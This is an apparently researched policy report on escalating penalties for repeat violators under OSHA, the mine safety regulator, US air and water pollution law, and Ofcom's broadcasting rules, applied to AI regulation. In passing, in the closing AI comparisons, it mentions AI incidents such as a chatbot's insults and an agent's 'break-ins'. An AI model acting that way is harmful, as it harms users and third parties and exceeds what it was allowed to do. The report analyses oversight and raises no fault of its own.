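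In July 2025 OSHA increased its discounts on fines. Employers with 11 to 25 workers now get 70% off instead of 60%, even for repeated violations, so their fines for those fell by a quarter. OSHA also doubled the discount for a good record from 10% to 20%, and the Department of Labor announced new guidelines for a 15% discount for employers that correct a hazard immediately. Neither of these two discounts applies to repeated violations, so both widen the gap in fines between cooperative and evasive firms, in line with Scholz's model.

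But the fines are small once you account for the chance of an inspection. *OSHA's Wall of Shame* (Feldman and Silverstein, 2016) cites a union estimate that federal officials would need 145 years to inspect every workplace once. If inspections were random, the expected cost of a maximum fine would be about $114 a year for a serious violation and $1,141 for a repeat. In practice, many inspections follow complaints or accidents, so dangerous workplaces are more likely to be inspected. Still, a tenfold fine for a repeat violation deters little if the employer expects never to be inspected again.

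That expectation has probably become more common. *Apparent Downward Trend in OSHA Enforcement* (Deffebach, Kapoor and Keller, 2026) reports figures from a letter by six Democratic senators. OSHA carried out 23,531 inspections from April to September 2025, 20% fewer than in the same months of 2024, and citations for willful violations fell by 42%.

### The Severe Violator Enforcement Program

OSHA's other response to repeat violators is to come back and look again. Since 2010 it has kept a public list of employers that get extra attention, which makes it a real version of Harrington's watched group. OSHA's *Severe Violator Enforcement Program (SVEP)* (2022) sets out the current rules. OSHA lists an employer if a single inspection meets any one of these criteria:

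- A worker died or at least three went to the hospital, and OSHA finds a directly related serious violation that was willful, repeated or never fixed. A willful violation is one that shows intentional disregard for the law or plain indifference to workers' safety.
- OSHA finds at least two willful, repeated or unfixed violations in the most dangerous category, even if nobody was hurt.
- OSHA treats the case as "egregious" and cites each instance of a violation separately.

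OSHA does not combine violations from separate inspections. A company could have one highly dangerous repeat violation in each of five inspections and never meet the second criterion, which is strange for a program aimed at repeat offenders.

Until 2022 the second criterion also covered only certain hazards, such as falls and amputations. That was partly why Nebraska Railcar Cleaning Services stayed off the list, even though OSHA had been citing it and its majority owner's other companies since 2005. In April 2015 an explosion killed two of its workers inside a tank car, and OSHA listed the company six months later. The list had roughly 500 employers when OSHA dropped the restriction. Construction Dive reported that Doug Parker, then head of OSHA, expected the new criteria to add 80 to 100 a year.

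Once an employer is on the list, OSHA must inspect it again within two years after the citation becomes final, and preferably within one, even if the employer has already sent proof that it fixed the hazard. If OSHA has reasonable grounds to suspect a wider problem, it also inspects the employer's similar sites. It normally tries to visit all of them if there are ten or fewer, and otherwise picks ten at random.

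OSHA is also supposed to seek stricter settlements that cover the whole company and require it to hire a safety consultant, send in its injury records every quarter and report serious injuries immediately. The settlement should also include the employer's consent to a federal court order enforcing its obligations. OSHA is supposed to consider seeking such an order in every listed case where one seems necessary, but it can get one only after the commission has made the citation final.

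As written, the rules for leaving the list are good. An employer can leave three years after OSHA accepts its proof that it has fixed the hazards, provided it has also paid its fines, kept to any settlement, had at least one more inspection and received no further serious citations for related hazards at any related site. The three years become two if the employer agrees to one of the tougher settlements and sets up a safety management system, which an independent expert approved by OSHA must verify. Before 2022 the three years ran from the date of the final order, so an employer could use up some of that time before fixing anything.

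The timing at the start is worse. OSHA lists an employer as soon as it issues the citations, and removes the employer if an appeal or settlement reduces them below the threshold. Eric Conn, a lawyer who defends employers, complained to Feldman and Silverstein that a citation is "nothing more than an allegation". But OSHA can't do the mandatory follow-up inspection until the citation is final. An employer that appeals therefore gets the bad publicity right away and the follow-up perhaps years later. The opposite order would make more sense for workers' safety.

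### The mine regulator's unused power

According to Feldman and Silverstein, OSHA has no authority to shut down a dangerous workplace. By contrast, a 1977 law lets the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), also part of the Department of Labor, take tougher action against a mine with a "pattern of violations". This could include closing the mine, according to ProPublica's *Lack of leadership by mine safety regulators put miners at risk*. Only "significant and substantial" violations count toward a pattern, roughly those that could contribute to a serious accident or illness.

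The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010) describes how MSHA failed to use its power over mines with repeated violations. Congress had left MSHA to define a pattern. Its first proposal, in 1980, listed ten factors for flagging a mine and five more for deciding whether a pattern existed. Commenters objected that this was complex, statistical and vague, and MSHA withdrew it in 1985. The final rule, issued in 1990, limited MSHA's power in ways the law did not. For nearly 17 years after that, local offices used their own judgment and put no mines into pattern status.

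In 2007 MSHA started using a computer program to score mines. Claims Journal (2010) reported that five rounds of screening produced an initial list of 89 mines. MSHA issued only one pattern notice, in 2008, and did not enforce it because the appeals commission had modified some of the citations behind it. The agency acknowledged in the Department of Labor's *MSHA responds to inspector generals alert memorandum* that it had limited how many mines it targeted because it lacked resources. The inspector general also found that MSHA had not monitored whether flagged mines carried out their improvement plans.

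On 5 April 2010, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine had a long record of violations, but the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) had not listed it as having a potential pattern of violations. According to the Department of Labor's *Statement of US Secretary of Labor Hilda L. Solis* (2010), the program used to screen mines ignored final orders for penalties that the company had neither paid nor contested after a first demand letter. Upper Big Branch had eight such orders, and if the program had counted them, MSHA could have put the mine on notice of a potential pattern in October 2009.

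Solis argued that the error had not affected the disaster. A mine on notice had 90 days to cut its significant and substantial violations by 30% or bring them below the industry average. Upper Big Branch cut them by nearly 65% between October and December 2009 without any notice, so it would have passed. The Department had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and a warning might have prompted Massey to make changes that the violation count would not reflect. But if Solis was right, the rule had a more serious flaw than the computer error. A mine could pass the improvement test easily and still explode about three months later, because the test measured recent violations, which were a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. An AI regulator that ended its scrutiny after one good quarter could make the same mistake, especially with a fault that is rare and severe.

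The numbers can also be wrong because operators under-report. Safety+Health's *MSHA puts two former Massey mines on potential POV notice* reported that audits in 2011 found 24 injuries that two other former Massey mines had left out or recorded inaccurately.

Joseph Main, the head of the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), accepted all ten of the inspector general's recommendations and promised simpler criteria. MSHA had failed because it defined a pattern of violations so carefully that almost no mines met the definition, and because it had too few staff to follow up on the mines that did.

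### Do inspections and publicity work?

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) is the best-known study of ordinary inspections. It compared 409 workplaces that California's safety agency had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs, with no detectable harm to sales, jobs or business survival, according to Levine's testimony to Congress (2012).

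The same three researchers later ran a much larger study and found a smaller effect. OSHA had used a lottery to choose which of the most hazardous workplaces outside construction to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, covers 13,251 workplaces that were in the lottery between 2001 and 2010. The selected workplaces had 3% fewer serious injuries over the year of the lottery and the next three years. Only about 80% of them were inspected, and for those the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). If the effect is real, inspections are good value, because each one costs about $3,400 and OSHA therefore spends roughly $4,250 for every serious injury it prevents.

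The Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016) examined the effects of inspections and of letters warning workplaces about their high injury rates, using a randomized trial with 2,520 worksites and a second study with 7,045 that relied on cutoffs in OSHA's targeting rules. Neither found a statistically significant effect on injuries, and the trial found none on compliance either. The estimates leaned toward fewer injuries after inspections at the highest-priority sites, which is compatible with a small effect like the one in the lottery study. Overall, inspections probably do reduce injuries, but by less than the 2012 study suggested.

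Penalties may matter as well as inspections. ISHN's *Study* (2015) describes a research review that found strong evidence for the effect of actual citations and penalties, but weaker evidence that firms improve merely because they might be inspected and fined. This complicates the case for escalation, which relies on firms responding to a penalty they have not yet received.

One study found that firms respond when OSHA publicizes violations at other firms. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about inspections that led to large fines. The cutoff, which OSHA did not announce, was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compared what happened around facilities just above the cutoff with what happened around those just below it, since the two groups should otherwise have been much alike. After a press release, nearby facilities improved their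 compliance and had fewer injuries. Johnson calculates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

In an earlier version of the paper, Johnson (2017), a press release about one facility was followed by 73% fewer violations at other facilities in the same industry within five kilometers. This happened only where unions were strong, which suggests that employers were worried about how their workers would react. The American Economic Association points out that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce the effect today. It is also unclear whose reaction would worry an AI deployer. Business customers' reactions might, if they could easily switch to another system.

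### Does escalation work?

None of those studies tests whether a harsher response to a second violation works better than repeating the first response. The lottery treated workplaces the same regardless of past violations, and the press releases depended on the size of the fine. A regulator could accept all of this evidence and still decide to inspect and publicize more without raising penalties for repeat violations.

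Research on repeated inspections of the same site offers slightly more direct evidence on whether the threat of larger fines deters repeat violations. Johnson cites an estimate by Ko and colleagues (2010) that an OSHA inspection leads to 28% to 48% fewer violations at later inspections of the same facility. But after an inspection, an employer has learned what the inspector looks for, perhaps paid a fine, and become liable for a much larger one if it repeats the violation. The estimate combines these effects, so we cannot tell from it how much the threat of the larger fine contributed.

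The severe-violator program is a more direct test, but nobody seems to have evaluated it properly. OSHA's *Severe Violator Enforcement Program White Paper* (2013) reviews the first 191 cases and mostly measures whether OSHA did what it had promised. By February 2012, OSHA had completed follow-up inspections in 39 of them. It had tried to inspect in another 56 and given up, usually because the site had closed or the work had ended. All but four of those 56 were construction cases, and most involved firms with 25 or fewer workers. Sixty-six cases were still under appeal.

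OSHA thought the program was off to a strong start and pointed out that no follow-up inspection had produced a new severe-violator case. This is weak evidence because a new case generally required an inspector to find several more willful, repeated or unfixed violations in a single visit, or one linked to a death. The count also leaves out the firms that disappeared. The paper had no comparison group and did not measure injuries at the listed firms.

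The review provides more information about the program's drawbacks. Employers contested 44% of the severe-violator cases, compared with 8% of OSHA's cases nationally. OSHA found this predictable because these employers had much more to lose. But follow-up inspections have to wait for appeals to finish, so the harsher treatment delayed the inspections that the program was meant to guarantee. OSHA made little use of most of the other tools. Only seven cases led to inspections at an employer's other sites, and only one required OSHA to ask its lawyers to seek a court order. Tougher settlements were more common, with 67 agreed.

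The program that this one replaced in 2010 failed for a different reason. Its criteria were so broad that OSHA did not have enough staff to keep up with the cases, and an inspector general's audit found that the agency had not properly followed up on most of them.

Later reporting shows that the follow-up problem persisted. When Feldman and Silverstein analyzed the list in 2016, OSHA had not re-inspected 167 of the 523 employers on it. One of them, Atlantic Drain Service in Boston, had been listed since 2012. In October 2016, two of its workers drowned or suffocated in a flooded trench. This case does not prove that the program fails, because the list is made up of dangerous employers, some of which would have had deaths anyway. Thomas Kochan, a professor at MIT, told the reporters that there had not been "a really good objective evaluation".

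OSHA's rules would let researchers test whether tougher sanctions reduce repeat violations. The penalty multiplier for a first repeat violation rises from two to five when an employer has more than 250 workers, so they could check whether firms just above that size repeat their violations less often than firms just below it. They could also compare employers whose earlier citations are slightly less than five years old with those whose citations are slightly older. For the severe-violator program, they could compare employers that had two highly dangerous repeat violations in one inspection with those that had only one. Those groups would differ in other ways, but the comparison would still be better than anything OSHA has published about the program.

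## How does environmental law deal with repeat violators, and does it work?

Evidence on escalating sanctions is better for pollution than for workplace safety, because American regulators keep records of violations, inspections and fines at more than 100,000 plants. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets policy, and state agencies do much of the enforcement.

In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) used those records to estimate what escalation achieves under the Clean Air Act. Their example is a large oil refinery in Texas, which had committed only minor violations until 2011, when someone closed a valve that should have stayed open and a pipeline leaked benzene. Regulators made the refinery a "high priority violator", which meant closer scrutiny and higher fines. In 2012 it had another minor release, much like the ones before the leak, and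 this time regulators doubled the fine. The refinery returned to normal scrutiny in 2013, after making two investments in pollution control and monitoring.

### Three numerical rules

EPA adopted the term "high priority violation" in 1998. Under its *Issuance of Policy* (1998), a plant became a high priority violator if it met any of ten criteria, such as lacking a required permit, failing an emissions test or breaking the terms of an earlier order. One criterion covered "chronic or recalcitrant" violators, which stayed below the other thresholds but broke the rules so continually that federal and state regulators agreed to treat them as high priority. The policy also had a table showing how far, and for how much of the time, emissions could exceed a limit before a violation became high priority. For several kinds of measurement, the threshold was 15% above the limit.

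EPA's *Revision of U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's Enforcement Response Policy* (2014) cut the criteria to six and dropped both the table and the chronic-violator criterion. A plant now qualifies if it exceeds one of the main federal emission limits by any amount, continuously or intermittently, over at least seven days. EPA presumes that the violation is continuing unless the state agency has good evidence that it has stopped and is unlikely to recur. A similar presumption would make sense for AI faults, since a month without incidents may just be luck.

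The Clean Water Act's test for "significant noncompliance" is based on the size and frequency of violations. A plant fails the test if its monthly average for a pollutant exceeds the permit limit in four months out of six, or exceeds a fixed multiple of that limit in two months out of six. Regulators apply the test separately to each pollutant and each discharge pipe, according to the text of the regulation on FindLaw, so three months of too much ammonia and one month of too much copper do not count as four months. A plant is also in significant noncompliance if it fails to achieve final compliance within 90 days of the date in a permit or order, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2018).

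Regulators do not have to penalize a discharger that fails the water test. California limits this discretion by requiring the state to impose at least a minimum penalty when a discharger exceeds its limits for the fourth time within six months. The mandatory minimum does not apply to the first three violations.

These rules can treat the same record quite differently. For example, two hypothetical plants might each have a monthly limit of 100, with a reading of 140 or more counting as a wide margin.

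| Month | Plant A | Plant B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January | 104 | 90 |
| February | 95 | 150 |
| March | 106 | 92 |
| April | 108 | 88 |
| May | 98 | 160 |
| June | 103 | 91 |

Under the federal water test, Plant B is in significant noncompliance in May because of its two large readings, and Plant A is in June because of its four small ones. California's fourth-violation rule applies only to Plant A, in June. The air rule counts days, so suppose Plant A was slightly over the limit for a few days in each of its bad months, while Plant B had a two-day spike each time and can prove it fixed the cause. Plant A becomes a high priority violator by March because its violations kept recurring. Plant B probably doesn't, unless regulators agree to add it as a special case.

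Plant B exceeded its limit by a total of 110 units and Plant A by 21, so two of the three rules miss the worse polluter. A small change in one reading can also change whether a rule applies. If Plant A's June reading had been 99 instead of 103, neither water rule would have caught it.

### How scrutiny rises

Under the 1998 policy, high priority violators faced much more attention than other plants. An earlier draft by Blundell and colleagues gives averages per quarter for 2007 to 2013:

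| Plant's status | Chance of an inspection | Average fine | Chance of a new violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 | 0.3% |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 | 3.2% |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 | 9.3% |

The average fine for a high priority violator is about 13 times the average for a regular violator. This may be partly because high priority violators commit worse violations, but EPA's penalty rules also take a plant's history into account. A plant could leave high priority status only by resolving all of its outstanding violations, including any too minor to have put it there.

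The policy also sets deadlines for regulators, which could prevent the kind of neglect seen at OSHA and the mine regulator. Under the 2014 version, a state agency must notify the plant within 45 days of identifying a high priority violation. It should have issued a binding order or passed the case to prosecutors within 180 days. If it has done neither after 24 months, EPA's regional office must tell headquarters and assess whether the federal government should step in. However, the policy sets no deadline for finally resolving a case.

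The 2014 policy also made it easier to take violations off the list. State and federal regulators can agree to remove a violation if the evidence turns out to be weak. They can also agree to remove one that is over if the public faces no identifiable threat and further oversight isn't worth the money.

### Why go easy on the first violation?

Blundell and colleagues make the theoretical case in their appendix with a two-period model. In each period, a plant has a probability *p* of a new violation, and inspectors find every violation. A plant with a violation in the first period can pay for an investment that clears the violation with probability *q*. Without the investment, the violation remains. The regulator wants the plant to invest, but it also wants to impose as few fines as possible because imposing them is costly.

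Suppose that the investment costs 100, *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.8, and that a plant invests if it at least breaks even. The regulator could use any of these rules:

- **A fine for each outstanding violation.** Investing removes 0.8 violations on average from the second period, so the fine has to be 125 to make it worthwhile. The plant pays 125 in the first period, before it has had a chance to fix anything, and 87.5 on average in the second.
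- **A fine only for having two violations at once.** The plant has a 0.5 chance of ending up with two if it doesn't invest and a 0.1 chance if it does. A fine of 250 makes that difference worth 100. The plant invests and pays 25 on average.
- **A fine only for failing to invest.** A fine of 100 in the second period is enough. The plant invests and pays nothing, even if the repair fails.

All three rules lead the plant to invest, but the expected fines fall from 212.5 to 25 to zero. Fining the plant in the first period achieves nothing here because the violation has already happened. The last rule requires the regulator to know how the plant responded to the first violation.

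Escalation has a further advantage when the regulator cannot tell which plants would find repairs expensive. Plants with cheap repairs will invest while they are regular violators and fines are low, while the others will wait until they face the higher fines. So the regulator doesn't need to sort plants in advance or impose the higher fines on everyone.

### The Clean Air Act estimate

Blundell and colleagues studied 107,705 plants in seven industrial sectors, using about 2.4 million quarterly observations. Plants were in compliance in 95.6% of those observations, and only 4.2% of plants were ever high priority violators.

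In each quarter of the model, the regulator decides whether to inspect a plant, learns something about its compliance, and then sets any fine and the plant's status. A plant out of compliance decides whether to invest in pollution control. An investment takes effect over the next two quarters and may not work. In the data, 49% of high priority violators that invested were back in compliance a quarter later, 26% had become regular violators, and 25% were still high priority violators.

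The researchers had no direct data on what investments cost the plants, so they inferred it from behavior. If plants invest when it would save them $300,000 in expected fines, but not when it would save them $200,000, the cost is presumably in between. They allowed for several types of plant. For the most common type, 44% of the total, an investment was equivalent to a fine of $450,000, and each quarter in high priority status was equivalent to a fine of $5,600, on top of the actual fines and inspections.

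With these costs they could predict how plants would respond to other systems of fines. The main results, per plant per quarter, are as follows:

| | Current system | Flat fines, same total | Flat fines, same damage | Double fines for high priority violators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plants in high priority status | 1.4% | 30.8% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Average fine | $320 | $320 | $1,980 | $360 |
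| Pollution damage | $1.53 million | $4.04 million | $1.53 million | $1.48 million |

Under flat fines, regular and high priority violators in the same region and industry would pay the same amount if their pollution were about equally harmful. If regulators switched to flat fines and collected the same total, pollution damage would rise by 164%. To hold damage at its current level under flat fines, they would have to collect 519% more. Making escalation steeper by doubling the fines for high priority violators would reduce damage by only about 3%.

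The draft by Blundell and colleagues also simulated charging violators for all the extra damage they do, which is close to the standard economic advice to base fines on harm. In the simulation, average fines rose from $300 to $54,760, and damage fell by 13%. So if fines cost society nothing, the current system allows too much pollution, but its advantage is that it works with fines a regulator could realistically collect.

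### What the estimate depends on

The 164% figure is very uncertain because the standard error on the $4.04 million is $1.19 million. The true increase could plausibly be under 10% or over 300%. The result for fines looks more reliable. In the draft, which had a nearly identical estimate, the 95% confidence interval for the average fine ran from $1,560 to $5,150, and even the bottom of that range is about five times the current level.

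The 164% figure also depends on holding total fines constant. In the simulation, the share of plants out of compliance rises from about 5% to 33%, so the same total is spread over many more violators, and the average fine per violating plant falls from roughly $6,500 a quarter to under $1,000. Much of the extra pollution may therefore come from low fines for all violators, and a regulator that abolished escalation would be unlikely to let fines fall that far.

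Differences between plants matter even more. When the draft assumed that all plants had the same costs, damage rose by only 21% under flat fines with the same total. The version with several types of plant fits the data better. Plants that invest once are much more likely than others to invest again soon, which suggests that costs vary. But the researchers inferred most investments from codes that regulators enter when they close a case. A plant with three open cases that closed in different quarters could look as if it had invested three times, which would exaggerate the differences between plants.

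The codes are an imperfect measure of investment. In Texas, Blundell and colleagues could check them against state records of pollution control equipment. The two were strongly correlated, but only 45% of the supposed investments at plants in both sets of records had a new device within four quarters. Some of the others may have been repairs that didn't require one.

A more basic limitation is that plants in the model do nothing to prevent violations. Violations arise by chance, and a plant makes a decision only once it is out of compliance. The researchers point out that real plants may also improve their everyday procedures when escalation is stronger, in which case the model understates the value of escalation. But flat fines high enough to keep damage constant would make a first violation far more expensive than it is now. If that made plants more careful from the start, the 519% figure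 would be too high.

The simulations also leave inspections unchanged. Regulators still inspect high priority violators more often, even under flat fines, because the researchers could not observe how a different inspection policy would change what regulators learn. The estimate therefore covers escalating fines and the other burdens of being labeled a high priority violator, but not escalating inspections. Finally, it assumes that plants had adjusted to the enforcement system before the period the data cover. That seems reasonable for a policy that started in 1999, but would not be for a new system of AI regulation.

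Flat fines would probably have to be several times higher to control pollution as well as escalating fines do. The 164% figure deserves much less weight.

### Does other evidence agree?

Florida provides a more direct test because it increased penalties for plants with priority violations. Plants across the state then cut their emissions and improved their compliance, including plants not yet subject to the higher penalties. Plants for which compliance was probably most expensive improved the most. The results held up in comparisons with plants in nearby southern states. This is what one would expect if firms change their behavior now to avoid harsher treatment later.

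EPA's watch list suggests that attention affects compliance, as well as financial penalties. The list tracked high priority violators that were slow to resolve their violations. It was internal until late 2011, when some of the plants' names became public. *The Clean Air Act Watch List* (2016), by Evans, found that a plant's chance of being in violation fell by 10 to 15 percentage points after it first went on the list. EPA abolished the list in 2014.

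This evidence doesn't show how to divide a limited budget between frequent and occasional violators. Shimshack and Ward (2019) modeled that decision using Clean Water Act data. The answer depends on how strongly each group responds to enforcement and how much sanctions cost. A plant may violate often because compliance is expensive, in which case another fine might achieve more at a plant that rarely violates. The Florida result suggests the opposite, since the plants with the highest expected costs responded most.

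Duflo and colleagues (2018) worked with an environmental regulator in India to give extra inspections to a random group of plants. Compliance hardly improved, apparently because the extra inspections were assigned at random rather than to plants that the regulator's staff suspected of serious pollution. This is evidence against simply increasing the number of inspections, though the experiment did not test escalation.

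It also suggests that regulators' judgment is valuable, but two other findings are in tension with that. Kang and Silveira examined all recorded water quality violations in California from 2000 to 2014 and found that regulators gave different penalties for similar violations. Salimgarieva and Blundell (2025), in *Enforcing Regulation When Violations Are Heterogeneous*, found that limiting regulators' discretion reduced pollution. After EPA revised its criteria for serious violations in 2014, emissions fell more in the states most affected by the change, and the overall damage from factories, power stations and other fixed sources fell by 2.5%, or $2.4 billion a year.

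These results are compatible if local knowledge helps regulators decide where to look but local priorities distort their judgment of which violations are serious. The 2014 revision also shortened the list of serious violations, which may have let regulators concentrate on the worst ones.

*Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages* (Leisten and Vreugdenhil, 2026) is the most relevant recent study for companies with many sites. Texas gives each plant one compliance score based on its own record and another based on the records of all plants with the same owner, so a violation at one gas station can bring inspectors to the owner's other gas stations. The study covers 7,379 plants from 2012 to 2020 under water pollution and hazardous waste laws.

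Leisten and Vreugdenhil simulated a budget increase that raised each plant's chance of inspection by an average of 10 percentage points. For firms with several plants, the social cost of pollution was 55% lower when the extra inspections were targeted by the plant's own score than when they ignored the scores, and 76% lower when they were targeted by the owner's score. These costs are mostly the regulator's own valuation, inferred from where it sent inspectors, but more direct measures of pollution gave similar results.

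Linking an owner's plants may help inspectors see where else to look after a violation, or it may make the owner take more care everywhere because a violation at any plant has consequences for all of them. The extra care accounted for about 68 of the 76 percentage points of benefit. This effect depends on owners believing that the regulator will stick to its scoring system. Texas ignores an owner's plants in other states, and the study suggests that including them could improve the targeting.

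An AI deployer with several products may resemble an owner with several plants. But most of the Texas firms have a simple structure, often with one person responsible for compliance at all sites, while a large technology company might have separate teams that hardly talk to each other. A penalty for one team's product might therefore have less effect on the others.

### Why this is harder for AI

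A smokestack sensor takes readings whether or not anything has gone wrong, so a regulator can see how often a plant exceeds its limit. AI incidents are mostly discovered when someone notices them or the company searches its own records, as Anthropic and OpenAI did months later, so a deployer that never searches may have the fewest recorded incidents.

Environmental data are less complete than this comparison suggests, though. The national emissions inventory that Blundell and colleagues used is published every three years, and they could match it to only 59% of their observations for the relevant years. Regulators had recorded the pollutant for under 15% of violations. Researchers also tend to trust plants' own reports, reasoning that the penalty for deceiving regulators is much greater than the penalty for polluting. Escalation seems to work reasonably well despite these gaps, so an AI regulator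 wouldn't need perfect measurement either.

The lack of numerical limits for AI behavior is a bigger problem. A water permit contains a number, so everyone can agree that a reading of 150 is 50% over a limit of 100. No comparable number exists for a chatbot's insults or an agent's break-ins. The nearest equivalent is probably a failure rate on a fixed test, like the rates Anthropic measured when it simulated its worst incident. A regulator could cap this rate and count the tests that exceed the cap. But the test would cover only situations its designers had thought of, whereas a smokestack sensor measures whatever comes out.

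Plants also stay in one place and keep much of their equipment for years, so a regulator can easily connect a release in 2012 to a leak in 2011, and inspectors can see whether the owner has installed a new filter. A deployer might change the model, its instructions and its tools several times between two incidents. It can also announce a fix the same afternoon as an incident, but a regulator would need to test whether the fix works. Without such tests, the regulator could not use the cheapest rule in the two-period model, because it could not tell which deployers had made a real repair.

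Low fines for first violations are also riskier for AI than for air pollution. The Clean Air Act's low initial fines are tolerable partly because much of the damage from air pollution builds up over time, so a plant can usually spend a few months on repairs without causing a disaster, but an AI system's first serious incident could be its worst. An AI regulator could still adopt the closer scrutiny of repeat violators without the low first fines.

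## How do broadcasting regulators deal with repeated breaches?

Broadcasting regulators punish companies for their output, so their work resembles AI regulation more closely than inspecting trenches or smokestacks does. Their rules use words such as "harmful" and "impartial" and few numerical limits, so broadcasters can dispute whether two programs broke a rule in the same way. Broadcasters also need a license, which the regulator can revoke.

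### Ofcom's path from breach to sanction

Ofcom licenses commercial television and radio stations in Britain on condition that they follow its Broadcasting Code. It judges programs after they air. If a program broke the Code, Ofcom publishes a breach decision and often does nothing more. In *Ofcom Sanction Decision*, the law firm Wiggin counted 12 breach decisions against the channel GB News by the time Ofcom fined it in 2024.

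Ofcom can impose a sanction only if it finds that the breach was serious, deliberate, repeated or reckless. Its *Procedures for the consideration of statutory sanctions in breaches of broadcast licences* (2011), which it replaced in 2017, defined "repeated" broadly. A breach counted as repeated if the broadcaster broke the same rule again, did something similar to an earlier breach, or committed multiple breaches of other rules. The definition set no limit on how old the earlier breaches could be, whereas OSHA's rule limits both the kind and the age of the violations that count.

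The 2011 procedures list the sanctions in roughly ascending order:

1. An order not to repeat the program.
2. An order to broadcast a correction or a statement of Ofcom's findings.
3. A fine.
4. A shorter license or a suspension, for some types of license.
5. Revocation of the license, except for the BBC and two other public broadcasters.

Ofcom can combine these sanctions and does not have to start with the mildest. For most commercial broadcasters, the maximum fine is £250,000 or 5% of qualifying revenue, whichever is greater.

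Section 238 of the Communications Act 2003 sets out a separate procedure for revoking a television licensable content service license. Ofcom must first tell the broadcaster what to put right and by when. It can revoke the license only if the broadcaster fails to comply and the public interest requires it. Ofcom can also revoke a license if it no longer considers the company "fit and proper" to hold one. Under the 2011 procedures, a company might have only a few hours to respond in an urgent fit-and-proper case.

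### Twenty breaches and one small fine

Ofcom (2015) fined the company behind the channel NTV £20,000 after publishing findings of 20 breaches of the Code in 16 cases between April 2013 and September 2014. The programs had aired between May 2012 and June 2014.

The fine was for breaking a separate license condition, which requires a broadcaster to have working compliance procedures. Among other things, the broadcaster must employ enough people who know the rules and put someone senior enough to act immediately in charge. This condition avoids the problem of deciding which breaches are alike, because twenty breaches in 17 months are good evidence that a company's procedures do not work, even if the breaches have little else in common. An AI regulator could use a similar duty when a deployer's incidents look unrelated, as Grok's did.

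The penalty was weak. It came to £1,000 per breach and at most 8% of the maximum fine, and Ofcom imposed it 15 months after publishing the last of the breaches.

### GB News and the meaning of "repeated"

On 12 February 2024, GB News broadcast almost an hour of Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, answering questions from a studio audience. Ofcom's rules on major political matters require a wide range of views, in the program itself or in clearly linked programs broadcast at about the same time. GB News had hoped to make a similar program with Keir Starmer, then the Labour opposition leader, but had no agreement to do so. In October 2024, Ofcom fined the channel £100,000 and ordered it to broadcast a statement of the findings.

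GB News had already broken the same two rules twice. In March 2023, two Conservative members of parliament (MPs) had interviewed the Conservative finance minister on the channel. In June 2023, a presenter had discussed immigration with the leader of the Reform UK party, with little challenge to the guest's views. GB News argued that the Sunak program was different because the channel had planned a balancing program for it but not for the earlier two. It cited Ofcom's decision that a second breach of the same rule by another broadcaster, Loveworld, was not a repeat because the circumstances were too different.

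Ofcom replied that all three GB News programs had failed in the same way, by not giving viewers enough alternative views on a major political issue. That is reasonable, but it depends on describing the failure in fairly general terms. If Ofcom had described the failure as relying on a guest who had not agreed to appear, the Sunak program would have been a first offense. AI regulators will also be able to choose how to describe a failure, and companies will dispute their choices.

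Ofcom's case is stronger because it published the earlier decisions in September and October 2023, so GB News knew about both before the Sunak program. The June 2023 program, however, aired before Ofcom had ruled on the March one. Under a rule like OSHA's, only the Sunak program could count as a repeat.

GB News also argued that it had broken the Code only a handful of times in more than 25,000 hours of television, mostly live and much of it about politics. Ofcom gave it no credit for this, because following the Code is a condition of having a license. AI deployers will surely make the same argument, and it will be stronger because their systems have far more chances to break the rules.

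The fine was 40% of the £250,000 maximum. Ofcom gave particular weight to the prime minister's prominence, the approaching election and the fact that this was the channel's third such breach in eleven months. It found no evidence that the breach was deliberate or reckless. GB News asked why Ofcom had not sanctioned the BBC for a one-sided radio interview before the 2021 Scottish election. Ofcom answered that the interview lasted less than 13 minutes and was the BBC's first recorded breach of these rules.

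We cannot tell how much of GB News's £100,000 fine was for repetition, because the programs differed in several ways. Wiggin says it is unknown whether a first breach would have led to a fine at all. OSHA's multipliers are cruder, but they let an employer see how much its record added to the penalty.

### What the courts decided

GB News has taken Ofcom to court twice, with different results. In February 2025, the High Court quashed two other breach decisions, about programs presented by the Conservative politician Jacob Rees-Mogg. Ofcom had treated a politician presenting news as enough for a breach. According to 11KBW (2025), a barristers' chambers, the judge found this approach novel and said that broadcasters could not reasonably have foreseen it from the rule or Ofcom's guidance. BBC News' *GB News wins Ofcom legal challenge over Jacob Rees-Mogg shows* reports that Ofcom had never lost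 such a case before. Ofcom had to pay GB News's legal costs of £550,000.

Ofcom listed the Rees-Mogg decisions in the channel's compliance history but did not rely on them when it called the Sunak breach "repeated". If it had, the court's ruling would also have undermined the later fine. Any system of escalating penalties needs a way to recalculate later ones when a court overturns an earlier finding.

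The same judge ruled on the Sunak program on 4 December 2026. Crane (2026), writing for 11KBW, reports that the court dismissed the challenge to the breach decision and refused permission to challenge the sanction. The judge said GB News should have made other arrangements in case Labour did not take part: "There was no plan B." According to RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026), the channel is considering an appeal and plans to bring the format back in 2027. Ofcom had promised not to enforce the fine until the court ruled, which it did nearly 34 months after the broadcast.

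### When Ofcom revoked licenses

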